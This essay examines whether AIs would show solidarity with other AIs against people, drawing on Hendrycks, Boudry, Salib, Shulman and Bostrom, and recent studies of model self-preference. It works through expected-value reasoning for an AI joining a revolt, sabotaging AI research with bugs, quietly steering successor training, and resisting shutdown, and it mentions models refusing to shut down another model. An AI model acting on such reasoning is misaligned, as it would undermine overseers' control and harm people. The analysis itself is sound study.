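Kinship and exchange don't explain all the favouritism people show. In the minimal group experiments of the early 1970s, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues divided people at random but told them the groups reflected something trivial, such as which painter they preferred. Each person then divided rewards between anonymous members of the two groups, with nothing to gain personally. People favoured their own group, and some even accepted less for it to keep it ahead, much like choosing 11 points for an insider and 9 for an outsider over 13 for each.

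One explanation is that, outside the laboratory, people who share a trivial marker such as an accent often also share customs and depend on one another. People learn to expect more from someone who shares the marker, and they continue to do so even when the marker is meaningless.

A machine has no such history. It could still have learned the response from human writing, as Hu and colleagues' "We are" sentences suggest, and the label "AI" might then be enough to make it favour other AIs. But Tajfel's results aren't specific to that label. If any shared label will do, telling a model that it and its user are on the blue team should produce as much favouritism as telling it that it and another model are both machines.

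### Hendrycks on natural selection

So far, people have decided what AI training rewards. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that people will lose much of that control to competition, which will shape AIs as evolution shaped animals. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The conditions don't require DNA or even reproduction. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where Chrome spread and Internet Explorer died out while rivals copied Chrome's features. AIs seem to meet the conditions too, because companies build many kinds, reuse the data and designs of earlier models, and imitate whatever sells.

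He expects competition to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an AI at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so they will sometimes win business that the first company's agents can't. Other companies then copy the second one or lose customers.

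Hendrycks has three reasons to think that selfish AIs would still cooperate with one another and leave people out:

- People rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens have little to offer them. Very capable AIs may find that people have little to offer, while other AIs remain useful.
- Humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI, whereas AIs have a lot in common with one another. Kin selection should therefore make them nepotistic. (Hendrycks states Hamilton's inequality the wrong way round, but his argument needs only the correct version.)
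- A group of AIs gains nothing by including people who don't contribute, and AIs are likely to see one another as their group. Chimpanzees cooperate within their troop and attack other troops.

The step from selfishness to solidarity is the weakest part of Hendrycks's argument. One of his own examples of selfishness is the male lion that kills cubs fathered by rivals so that their mother will mate with him. Natural selection favoured this behaviour even though the cubs belonged to the lion's own species. Two AIs that do the same work likewise compete for customers and chips, often more directly than either competes with a person. Hendrycks also warns that unchecked evolution could produce a world of AIs "locked in perpetual conflict".

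The kinship argument also uses the wrong measure. Hamilton's *r* compares individuals with their own population, so two AIs aren't kin just because they have more in common with each other than with outsiders. On the group selection argument, a commenter on *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal* observed that selection works faster among individuals than among groups. The argument from ravens is the best of the three, but it implies that AIs will drop unhelpful partners of any kind, including obsolete AIs.

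### Breeders and ferals

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object to the earlier step, from competition to selfishness. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions just as wolves do. They vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. But many breeds are meek because breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from mating. The result depends on who controls reproduction. So far people decide which AIs to copy and which to discard, and they mostly want obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich don't think this makes AIs safe, since an army could breed AIs to be lethal, as some people have bred vicious dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and copied themselves without supervision.

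An AI that understood its breeders' criteria might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would have to be selfish already to do so, so the argument assumes what it is meant to explain. That is a fair point about where selfishness first comes from, but a trait already present at a low level can spread if it comes with something breeders reward, as the hidden goal did in the calculation with broken tests. The comparison with dogs is reassuring only to the extent that developers can see what they are selecting.

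The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels share this worry in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They think the comparison with farm animals is too comforting, because farmers breed for milk or size, while developers breed AIs for intelligence, and people's control over AIs depends on outthinking them. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that decades of breeding better chess programs haven't made them any harder to control. That example is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent can run code and use the internet.

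In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that testers can judge complex AIs only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures easy to miss. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by breaking into other computers. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders succeeded for millennia without understanding genetics. He also quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's point that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", and that whole systems don't face pressure to survive. This agrees with the example of A and B. Reward acts on behaviour, and a copy's survival makes no difference unless someone selects for it.

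Both sides want to stop self-copying AIs from spreading. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, reports that Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AIs to stay under complete, centralised human control. Boudry supports banning self-replicating agents but expects some to get loose eventually. Attempts to remove them would then favour the ones hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

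The best evidence on whether feral AIs would side with one another comes from Tierra, a closed digital world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. They evolved into parasites that exploited other programs, and then into parasites of those parasites. The programs had much in common and no humans to compete with, and they preyed on each other. They were far too simple to reason about alliances, so Tierra shows only what selection does without reasoning. If feral AIs did appear, Boudry expects people to use well-behaved AIs to hunt them, which would put machines on both sides.

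### Alliance without affection

An AI that can reason might join other machines against people simply because it expects to gain. Suppose an AI gets half of what it wants while people are in charge, a value of 0.5, and other AIs invite it to join a revolt. If the revolt fails, the AI gets nothing. If it succeeds, the AI gets *v*, which depends on what the winners do with their power. If the chance of success is *p*, joining is worth *pv* on average, so the AI should join only if *pv* > 0.5.

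If the rebels are exact copies that want the same things, their victory gives the AI everything it wants, so *v* = 1 and it should join if success is more likely than not. If the rebels have other goals and *v* is only 0.3, it should refuse even when success is certain.

| Who would win | *v* | When joining pays |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies with the same goals | 1 | *p* above 50% |
| A different AI with similar goals | 0.8 | *p* above 62.5% |
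| A group of people with similar goals | 0.8 | *p* above 62.5% |
| An AI with other goals | 0.3 | Never |
| One exact copy, if each wants only its own output and they split the gains | 0.5 | Never |

Only shared goals matter in this calculation, so it makes no difference whether the partner is a machine. The last row uses Salib's point that an AI valuing only its own output creates a competitor when it copies itself. He thinks such goals are likely to be the default, because training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself rather than for results regardless of who achieves them. Team rewards could change this, so training copies as a team may also make them better potential allies against people.

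The result also depends on how much of what it wants the AI gets under human rule. If it got only 0.1, revolting with a partner whose victory would give it 0.3 would be attractive whenever the chance of success was above a third. An AI with a modest goal that people already satisfy has almost nothing to gain from a revolt.

The answer "never" relies on people staying in charge if the AI refuses. Suppose the revolt will go ahead anyway, with an 80% chance of success, and the winners have promised 0.3 to their allies and nothing to anyone else. Joining is worth 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Staying out is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, because the AI keeps its 0.5 only if the revolt fails. The AI should therefore join, even though it would prefer that the revolt had never started. A person in the same position would have the same reason to join. This also depends on the winners keeping their promise once they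 no longer need the AI's help, which an AI with other goals might doubt.

### Copies that expect to think alike

Copies may have another advantage as allies. Salib suggests that an AI could partly infer the plans of an exact copy of itself, and that AIs might also show one another their code. Reading plans from code would be difficult because a neural network's goals are spread over billions of weights, so it may be easier for an AI to assume that its copy thinks as it does.

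Suppose two copies of an AI in separate rooms must each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both refuse, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Whatever the other copy does, refusing earns a copy one point more, so two selfish strangers would both refuse. But if a copy thinks the other will almost certainly make the same choice, it will probably get 3 points by cooperating and 1 by refusing, so it should cooperate.

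If the two copies make the same choice with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* on average and refusing is worth *q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 − 3*q*, so cooperating is better when *q* is above 2/3. This calculation treats a copy's own choice as evidence about the other's. Some decision theorists reject that reasoning because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. A copy that agreed with them would refuse.

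Copies of the same AI may not always reason alike. They receive different instructions, read different documents and often choose their words partly at random, so two copies can reach opposite conclusions about the same question. When copies do reason alike, it matters most for actions that work only if many agents take them. A single instance that disobeys achieves little, but ten thousand that reason the same way may all disobey or all comply. A developer who learns whether one instance is trustworthy therefore has some evidence about the rest.

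None of this requires the copies to care about each other. It also gives them no reason to favour AIs over people in general. A model from another company may reason quite differently, and a person would be as good a partner as another copy if the copy could predict that person's decisions well enough.

### Would an AI fear a better AI?

Salib's argument that AIs should fear more capable successors counts against solidarity between AIs of different generations. Giving the successor the same training wouldn't remove the danger. Suppose developers rewarded an AI for making paper clips, and it came to value bending metal because that was how it made them. It then trains a better AI on the same reward, and the new one discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. The new AI is better at earning the reward, but it will use up metal that the old AI wants to bend.

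Salib compares three abilities that an AI might acquire: improving itself, recognising the danger in doing so, and giving a successor its own goals. He thinks recognising the danger is the easiest and controlling a successor's goals the hardest. Most people understand the danger well enough to follow the plot of a *Terminator* film, but few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody knows how to guarantee a successor's goals. He therefore expects AIs to see the danger before they can improve themselves, and to hold back until they can pass on their goals. He predicts that progress will level off for a time around human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

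That levelling off hasn't happened. In July 2026 Müller and colleagues described AI models' capabilities as improving at an alarming rate, and researchers have built systems that improve their own code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Boudry discusses, a language model rewrites a coding agent to produce a new version, and tests set by people largely determine which versions go on to produce others. An agent that refused to be improved would produce no later versions. Any developer who keeps the models most useful for AI research will filter out reluctance in the same way, so the kind of selection Hendrycks describes works against Salib's prediction.

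His defenders can argue that AIs have had little control over their own development, and that current models may have no long-term goals to protect. Hao and Ho's unmodified models fit that description, since they often accepted being replaced. The failed forecast is therefore evidence against expecting this fear in today's models, but much weaker evidence about an AI that has such goals and controls its own development.

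That kind of AI has to judge whether refusing to build a successor would help. Suppose it currently gets 0.5 of what it wants, a successor with the same goals would get it 0.9, and one with different goals would get it nothing. It should build the successor only if the chance that their goals match is above 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. Salib's argument works well here, since few AIs could be that sure of a match.

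But suppose the AI's developer will replace it anyway, with a model that has a 10% chance of sharing its goals. Refusing to help is now worth only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the AI could raise the chance to 20% by helping with the training, helping would be worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Salib sees the likelihood that people will stop running obsolete models as a reason for AIs to obstruct AI research, for example by adding bugs to the researchers' code. It could equally be a reason to help with the research and quietly influence the result.

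An AI's refusal to improve itself can prevent more capable AI only if other developers and their AIs also hold back. Salib thinks AIs could arrange this more easily than people, partly because few AIs would be capable of improving themselves at first. But people worried about more capable AI would want the same thing. An AI that feared its successors would have a reason to work with those people, even against other machines, for as long as both wanted to stop the next model.

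## Could an impartial AI still put AIs above people?

An AI could also favor machines on principle, without caring about them as a group or expecting to gain anything. If it gave equal weight to everyone's welfare, whatever they are made of, and tried to maximize the total, it might conclude that the world's resources should go to AIs instead of people. Such reasoning already matters somewhat in practice, because some models have refused on moral grounds to shut down another model.

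### Adding up welfare

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more welfare than people out of the same resources. A digital mind doesn't need housing or medicine, and its owner can copy it as fast as hardware becomes available. It might also enjoy life more. Evolution limited human pleasure, so people enjoy food less as they get full and most other things less as they get bored, but a designer could leave these limits out. If welfare consists in getting what you want, a designer could also build minds with desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as a desire for at least fourteen stars to exist.

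In one of their examples, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. Suppose an AI has enough energy to support 1,000 people for a year, and a year of life is worth one unit of welfare to anyone, human or digital.

| Share of energy for people | Human welfare | Digital welfare | Total |
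|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 500 | 60,000 | 60,500 |
| 1% | 10 | 118,800 | 118,810 |
| 0% | 0 | 120,000 | 120,000 |

Any energy that goes to a person lowers the total, so the total is highest when people get nothing. Shulman and Bostrom reach the same result for simple utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the most total welfare. On that view, people should give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it is no longer useful.

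The AI doesn't have to be sure that digital minds have any welfare. If the probability that they do is *p*, and a year of digital life would then be worth *w* times as much as a year of human life, using the energy that supports one person to run digital minds instead would produce 120*pw* times as much welfare on average. This is more than the person's welfare whenever *pw* is above 1/120, or about 0.8%, so a 1% chance that digital minds enjoy life as much as people do would be enough. Nobody knows how to measure that chance, so an AI that favoured its own kind could estimate 2% instead of 0.5%, reach the conclusion it wanted, and still look impartial.

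### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that creating a new life is as good as continuing an existing one. Many people reject this. The philosopher Jan Narveson thought that morality is about making existing people happy, not about creating more happy people. An AI that agreed with him would have no reason to create 120,000 new minds. It might still want to run existing digital minds faster, since each would then have more years of experience in the same time.

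It also assumes that every copy counts separately. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine an AI that splits into a million copies, each of which collects an unemployment benefit and votes. The copies then merge back into one AI, which has a million benefits and whose candidate has won. If each copy counts, an AI can make its claim as large as it likes by copying itself. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. If 120 identical copies counted as one, the advantage in the example would disappear.

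The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse the claim that one digital mind can outweigh a person with the claim that many digital minds together can outweigh people. In the example above, the digital minds outweigh people only because there are more of them, since none has a stronger claim than any person. Someone who thinks that benefiting a greater number can't justify taking what a person needs to live could accept the arithmetic and still refuse to hand over the energy.

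But Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary egalitarian rules could cause trouble even without utilitarianism. If a state paid every mind the same basic income and digital minds multiplied quickly, the payment would fall below what a person needs to survive. If each mind had a vote, digital minds could soon outvote people on how to divide property. One remedy is to ask what rules we would want if people could do what digital minds can. If anyone could make adult duplicates of themselves, we would probably make them all share one vote. An impartial AI could accept that rule, because it doesn't depend on what anyone is made of.

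Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise, such as giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to people. This would produce almost as much total welfare as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think people might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could create enormous wealth. In the example above, though, 0.01% of the energy would support only a tenth of one person. Supporting everyone alive today on that share would take a total 10,000 times as large as what those people need. The AIs would also have to keep to the arrangement after they outnumbered people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. People's survival would then depend on how well developers can give an AI the goals they intend.

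An AI that reasons this way would have no special loyalty to other AIs. It would replace an old model as soon as a newer one produced more welfare from the same energy, and it would accept its own deletion for the same reason. It might not favour AIs at all. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if larger minds produce less welfare per unit of resources, the best use of resources is a vast number of tiny minds, and insects may already matter more in total than people.

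### Singer, Williams and the aliens

The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word "speciesism". *Science and Speciesism* quotes his definition of it as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. He thinks similar interests deserve equal consideration whoever has them, but not that all lives are equally valuable, since he accepts that a rich human life probably contains more happiness than a cow's. Under his principle, it is wrong to favour people just because they are human, or AIs just because they are AIs. An AI could still favour AIs because they would be happier without violating that principle.

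The philosopher Bernard Williams defends loyalty to humanity in *The Human Prejudice*. He argues, against some critics, that people can put human beings first without believing that humans matter most in the universe as a whole. They need only believe that human beings matter more *to us*. He doubts that the universe has a point of view from which anything could matter more or less.

Critics also say that "she's one of us" is no better as a reason than "he's white". Williams says that when racists had to justify themselves, they fell back on further claims, such as that black people were less intelligent, which were false. By contrast, if we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without needing to know anything else about them. Williams admits this difference doesn't prove that favoring humans isn't a prejudice. But he thinks his opponents have the same problem,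 because if they protect beings for their self-awareness, they have to explain why self-awareness matters. If they answer that we value it, he can reply that we value human beings too.

Singer's own answer is that suffering and happiness matter wherever they occur. Williams thinks that anyone who felt all the suffering in the world as vividly as their own, even for a moment, would want to annihilate the planet. Singer replied that an impartial observer would feel the happiness too. In *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), Grau defends Williams by suggesting that the happiness would be little consolation to anyone sane. Williams's argument may be a good reason for people not to aim at perfect impartiality, but it is a weaker reason for an AI, which might be able to take everyone's suffering into account without being overwhelmed.

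Williams ends with a story about wise, benevolent and fair-minded aliens who study human history and conclude that things will never get better in this part of the universe until human beings are gone. People who have given up all loyalty to their species might have to agree, and they couldn't be sure that any reluctance wasn't just another prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

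In the 2023 Conversations with Tyler episode *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas*, the economist Tyler Cowen said he didn't know any utilitarian who would fight for the aliens. Singer said he would be on their side if they had given human interests full weight and their calculations were right. He said he had no particular loyalty to his species above the general good, and that with everything at stake this wasn't like supporting a football team.

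Singer's answer depends on the calculations being right. In practice, people would hear the conclusion from the aliens, who would get the planet, so they should be suspicious of it. They should be equally suspicious if an AI concluded that resources should go to AIs, especially when the result could depend on whether it estimated a probability at 2% or 0.5%. A utilitarian with no loyalty to humanity could still refuse to act on such a calculation.

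### Would Williams's defence also cover AIs?

If people may favour people because they are "one of us", it seems that AIs may favour AIs for the same reason. Williams notes that we rarely have to state our loyalty to our species, because no other creature on Earth can give its own species as a reason. A language model can give being an AI as its reason. Milburn (2018), in *Nozick’s Libertarian Critique of Regan*, reports that the philosopher Robert Nozick considered a general principle that members of any species may give one another more weight than a neutral observer would. AIs aren't a species, but it is hard to see why a principle this general would exclude them.

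Someone who agrees with Williams could accept this and still side with people. Williams doesn't claim that the universe has given humanity a special permission, so his view isn't weakened if AIs can say the same about themselves. He quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Max Stirner, who thought that a tiger attacking him would be in the right, and that he would also be in the right to strike it down. Understanding why an AI was loyal to AIs wouldn't give people a reason to give way to it. But this answer leaves people with little to say to an AI that disagrees, beyond offering it a bargain. Williams himself suggests that two very different species might do best to live apart and agree not to attack each other.

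Another answer is that Williams defends a loyalty people already have, and his argument gives nobody a reason to create a new one. Hao and Ho's unmodified models showed little attachment to anything, so a developer who trained a model to be loyal to AIs would be creating a new loyalty, and could hardly defend it by pointing out that people are loyal to one another.

AIs may also not be the kind of group that inspires loyalty. Grau argues that the "human" in Williams's essay is an everyday idea of the kind of being we are, and doesn't depend on genetics. The philosopher Julian Savulescu imagined discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, and he concluded that species doesn't matter to us. Grau concludes instead that we would still regard them as human. If so, some AIs might count as "one of us" in that sense. Shulman and Bostrom also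 expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's, so "AI" may be too broad a category to inspire much loyalty.

Nozick's own attempt to explain why species might matter also favours people here. He thought we see each human as part of a texture of history, achievements and family ties, and other animals as part of a different one. A language model that learned from human writing is part of the human one, and AIs have hardly had time to make their own.

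### Loyalty to the people and AIs one lives with

Loyalty could also depend on relationships. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that only a being's psychology and social relationships can affect how much consideration it deserves. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a society in which some members are artificial, though neither they nor their friends know it, and think it would be cruel to care less about these members after finding out. They also think people who create an AI with a mind like ours would owe it more than they owe a human stranger, much as parents owe more to their own child.

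People often justify helping their own community first by saying that they share a life with its members. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this reason would also apply to AI advisers and personal assistants, since we may have closer ties to them than to strangers on the other side of the world. Another argument, from the forum discussion *Tyler Cowen on effective altruism December 2022*, is based on accountability. You may put your family first because your relationship with them makes you answerable to them, and a government may put its citizens first because they fund and elect it.

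If this is right, an AI should be most loyal to those who rely on it and can hold it to account. For most AIs today, these are people. An AI model that another company built, and that it has never dealt with, would be a stranger. Living people and present AIs might then belong to one group, and future people and future AIs would have a weaker claim on that group's loyalty. An AI with this kind of loyalty would refuse to let 1,000 living people die to make room for 120,000 new digital minds. It would also have some reason to object to deleting the AIs it works with to make room for better ones.

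This kind of loyalty favours people only as long as the AI's relationships are mostly with people. Developers increasingly run AIs in teams, and an agent that works mostly with other agents might owe most of its loyalty to machines, even if it had no preference for machines as such. Feelings can also be a poor guide to relationships. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine that ASIMO, a small, friendly-looking robot that Honda built to walk and dance, falls overboard at the same time as a human stranger. ASIMO cries out that it is dying, and a passenger who believes it saves the robot while the stranger drowns. They therefore want designers to build each AI so that it prompts people to care about it only as much as it deserves.

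## Do language models favour AIs over humans in tests?

Researchers test whether existing models put AIs first by having them choose between options, one of which is connected to AI. A model that picks the AI option may be showing in-group preference. But it may only prefer a writing style that AIs share, or options labelled with the name it uses for itself.

### A taste for model-written prose

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from a shopping website, 100 scientific papers and 250 film plots. Five language models then wrote their own descriptions of the same items. For the products, they worked from a plain list of features, without seeing the human descriptions. The same models then acted as shoppers or researchers. Each saw a human description and a model's description of one item, presented as two different items,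 and recommended one without being told who had written either description.

Some models tend to choose whichever option comes first. GPT-4, for example, picked the first film about 73% of the time. The experimenters therefore showed every pair in both orders.

Models might also choose model-written descriptions because they are better. To allow for this, Laurito and colleagues had 13 research assistants make the same kinds of choices, also without knowing who wrote each one. The researchers counted a preference as bias only if the models chose model-written text more often than people did.

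| Items | Model that wrote the descriptions | People chose the model's text | Models chose the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The difference is very large for products, moderate for most of the rest, and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Only six people judged each kind of item, so the human figures are rough. Laurito and colleagues call the result potential discrimination against humans as a class, meaning that the models' choices correlate with who wrote a text and with nothing else that matters. Sellers who write their own advertisements would lose sales because of this pattern, whatever its cause. But it doesn't show that the models cared who the author was, or even that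 they could tell.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to test whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. Every model that judged GPT-4's product descriptions chose them over the human ones at least 77% of the time, so GPT-4's frequent choice of its own descriptions is little evidence that it favours itself. Żatuchin estimated how popular each writer was with all the judges and how readily each judge chose model-written text from any source, then measured any preference these two factors didn't explain when a model judged its own writing.

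Overall, models chose their own text only about 2 percentage points more often than other models' text. They chose their own product descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time. The figures were 60.5% and 61.5% for abstracts, and 67.4% and 62.0% for films. Żatuchin then shuffled which judge counted as "self" for each writer, and 17 of the 120 possible arrangements gave an advantage at least as large. The test would almost certainly have detected an advantage of 5 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and asks readers to bear this in mind, but the counts come from the original researchers' public files.

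These five models, all from 2024 or earlier, preferred prose written by models. Solidarity among AIs could produce that preference, but predictability is a simpler explanation. Wataoka and colleagues, whom Żatuchin cites, found that models acting as judges give higher marks to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. Models trained on much the same web pages will tend to find the same prose predictable, so they may prefer each other's writing without any loyalty to AIs.

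### The job applicant who writes her own résumé

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found a strong preference of the same kind in hiring, where it could keep someone from getting a job. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use, and removed the short summary at the top of each. Several models wrote new summaries from the rest of the résumé. The researchers then asked a model, acting as a recruiter, to pick the stronger of its own summary and the human one.

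The researchers measured bias as the probability that the model acting as recruiter chose its own summary minus the probability that it chose the human's. After they controlled statistically for features such as length, tone and grammar, the gap for the five larger models was still between 67 and 82 percentage points. Because the model always chose one of the two summaries, a gap of 82 points means that it chose its own about 91% of the time.

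Statistical controls cover only the qualities that have been measured, so Xu and colleagues also hired 18 people to compare summaries. Each of the three models tested this way consistently chose its own summary, even where the judges thought the human-written one was better. In a simulation that shortlisted four of every ten résumés for interview, applicants who had used the recruiter's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation.

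When the competing summary came from another model instead of a person, the preference mostly disappeared. With the same statistical controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points and over those of Meta's Llama 3.3 by 15.5 points. GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own, and Llama showed little preference either way. When Xu and colleagues used the human judges' verdicts as the standard of quality, none of these differences was statistically significant. This is consistent with a comparison of 20 judging models by Yang and colleagues, which Żatuchin also cites. On pairs of answers of equal quality, eight of those models favoured their own answer and nine favoured the other one.

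Another of Xu and colleagues' results is harder to explain by style alone. They told the recruiter to focus on the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the text. Llama's gap between its own summaries and human ones fell from 79 points to 30, GPT-4o's from 82 to 61, and DeepSeek-V3's from 72 to 60. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that models recognise their own writing to some extent and favour it for that reason. But the recruiter might instead have given less credit for polish because it was told to focus on content.

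A majority vote between the recruiter and two much smaller models, which have little preference for their own summaries, reduced the gap to 30 points or less for all three. An employer could use this remedy without knowing which explanation is correct.

### A preference for whatever the model thinks it is

Unlike those two experiments, the 72 experiments in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* told models something about themselves. Their main method was a word game. The model sees two names, such as GPT and Claude, and a list of words, some pleasant ("love", "peace") and some unpleasant ("hate", "war"). It writes one of the names beside each word. If a model had no preference, about half of its pairings would favour GPT.

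GPT-4o favoured its own name almost every time on ChatGPT's public website, but the preference disappeared when it was tested through the interface that software developers use. The researchers worked out that the website begins each conversation with a hidden instruction naming the model, that the developers' interface doesn't, and that GPT-4o didn't know what it was unless told. They could therefore give it a true or false identity with a single line of text.

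| What GPT-4o had been told | Favoured GPT over Claude | Favoured GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Website, with its usual instructions | 90% | 98% |
| Developers' interface, no identity | 51% | 53% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 91% | 94% |
| That it was the rival model | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The models favoured whichever name they were told was theirs, even an invented one. When told they were "Kingo", which doesn't exist, they favoured Kingo and the fictitious company that had supposedly trained it. When told "You are not ChatGPT", they often leaned towards the other name, so seeing a name in the instructions wasn't enough to produce the effect.

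The preference also affected advice. In one test, the researchers posed as a hospital representative and asked how safe a medical chatbot was on a seven-point scale. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated a chatbot running on GPT at 4.77 and one running on Gemini at 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it rated them 4.57 and 5.12. The gaps are small, but models use only a narrow part of such scales. In 20 of 24 tests of this kind, models gave the higher rating to whatever matched their supposed identity. One of the 24 involved a job candidate who had praised one model and dismissed the other. Telling models to be neutral and unbiased made almost no difference.

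The researchers argue that the models weren't just playing a part, since a model playing an unbiased adviser should have stopped favouring itself. This isn't conclusive, because a network that has learned how people write might still speak well of itself, as people who call themselves fair-minded do. Either way, a line of text was enough to change which AI the model favoured, so it can't have a fixed preference for its own weights.

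This is the strongest preference in any of the experiments, and it is evidence against solidarity among AIs, because the one rated worse was another AI each time. The game exaggerates the hostility, because every unpleasant word has to go to one name or the other. But a model that valued AIs in general would have had no reason to rate a rival's medical chatbot as less safe.

The favouritism also extended to people. GPT-4o favoured Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, over Google's Sundar Pichai in 38% of comparisons when it was told it was ChatGPT, and in 9% when it was told it was Gemini. Pichai won under both identities, probably because he is better known and better liked in the training text. The group these models favoured included a company and its human chief executive, but not rival AIs.

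### When models know who is human

Two other studies told models who was an AI and who was a person. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, used a version of Tajfel's experiments, which sorted people into meaningless groups. They created 64 agents, split them into two groups, and had each agent divide points between two recipients by picking one of 13 options. In a simplified version, the options would range from 12 points for one recipient and none for the other to the reverse, with 6 each in the middle. An agent with no bias should choose an option near the middle.

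When both groups were AI agents, the agents shifted points towards their own group under all three sets of payoffs, which varied how much the other side lost for each point the agent's own side gained. When the experimenters said the other group was entirely human, the shift vanished and the agents chose near the middle. But when the agents were unsure whether the others were really human, the favouritism returned.

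Wang and colleagues think the models absorbed group favouritism from human writing and separately learned to treat people with consideration, a habit that operates only when a model believes it is dealing with a person. Hu and colleagues also traced the favouritism to human writing, based on their "We are" sentences.

The agents were fair to the humans and ungenerous to the other group of AIs, the reverse of what we would expect if they cared about AIs as such. The paper's title suggests that agents regard humans as outsiders, but the results fit that reading less well than indifference to unfamiliar AIs. The people at risk are those an agent mistakes for AIs in the other group, such as a customer whose emails read like a chatbot's. Such mistakes could do real harm, since it is getting harder to prove online that one is human.

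The other main test with labels, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), did find a difference in favour of AIs. It adapted a classic experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing everyone else in the room give the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time. In the new version, 12 open-weight models answered questions about line lengths, science and logic after seeing seven participants agree on a wrong answer. The researchers counted how often a model switched from the answer it gave on its own to the wrong one.

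When the models had no information about who the other participants were, they conformed to the wrong answers 13.3% of the time. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant, that some participants were "AI assistants like you" and that others were human. When the seven wrong answers came from AIs, conformity rose to 17.4%, a statistically significant increase. When they came from humans, it was 11.8%, which was not significantly different from the original rate.

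The same models were also tested with two other pairs of groups. One pair was each model's own family and OpenAI's GPT models, and the other was Group Blue and Group Green, with no explanation of what the colours meant.

| Division | Wrong answer from own group | Wrong answer from other group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 points |
| Own model family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 points |
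| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 points |

Models seem ready to take sides over almost any label, but the boundary between AIs and humans had the smallest effect of the three. A model discounted others' answers far more when told that they were in Group Green than when told that they were human.

The effect was also small compared with the one in people. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the wrong answers came from the participant's own group, and fell to 8% when they came from the other group. The rise was 26 points, against 4 for the models, but the comparison is loose because the people answered aloud in front of others and the models mostly answered exam questions.

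Even the 4 points may reflect trust in other AIs' knowledge rather than favouritism. Someone who learns that seven strangers disagree with her answer on a science quiz might reasonably worry more if they were scientists. An AI could likewise follow other AIs because it expects them to know more about the subject. The experiment can't separate this trust from loyalty, since agreeing with an AI doesn't benefit that AI. In the allocation task, where recipients gained or lost points and their knowledge was irrelevant, there was no preference for AIs over known humans.

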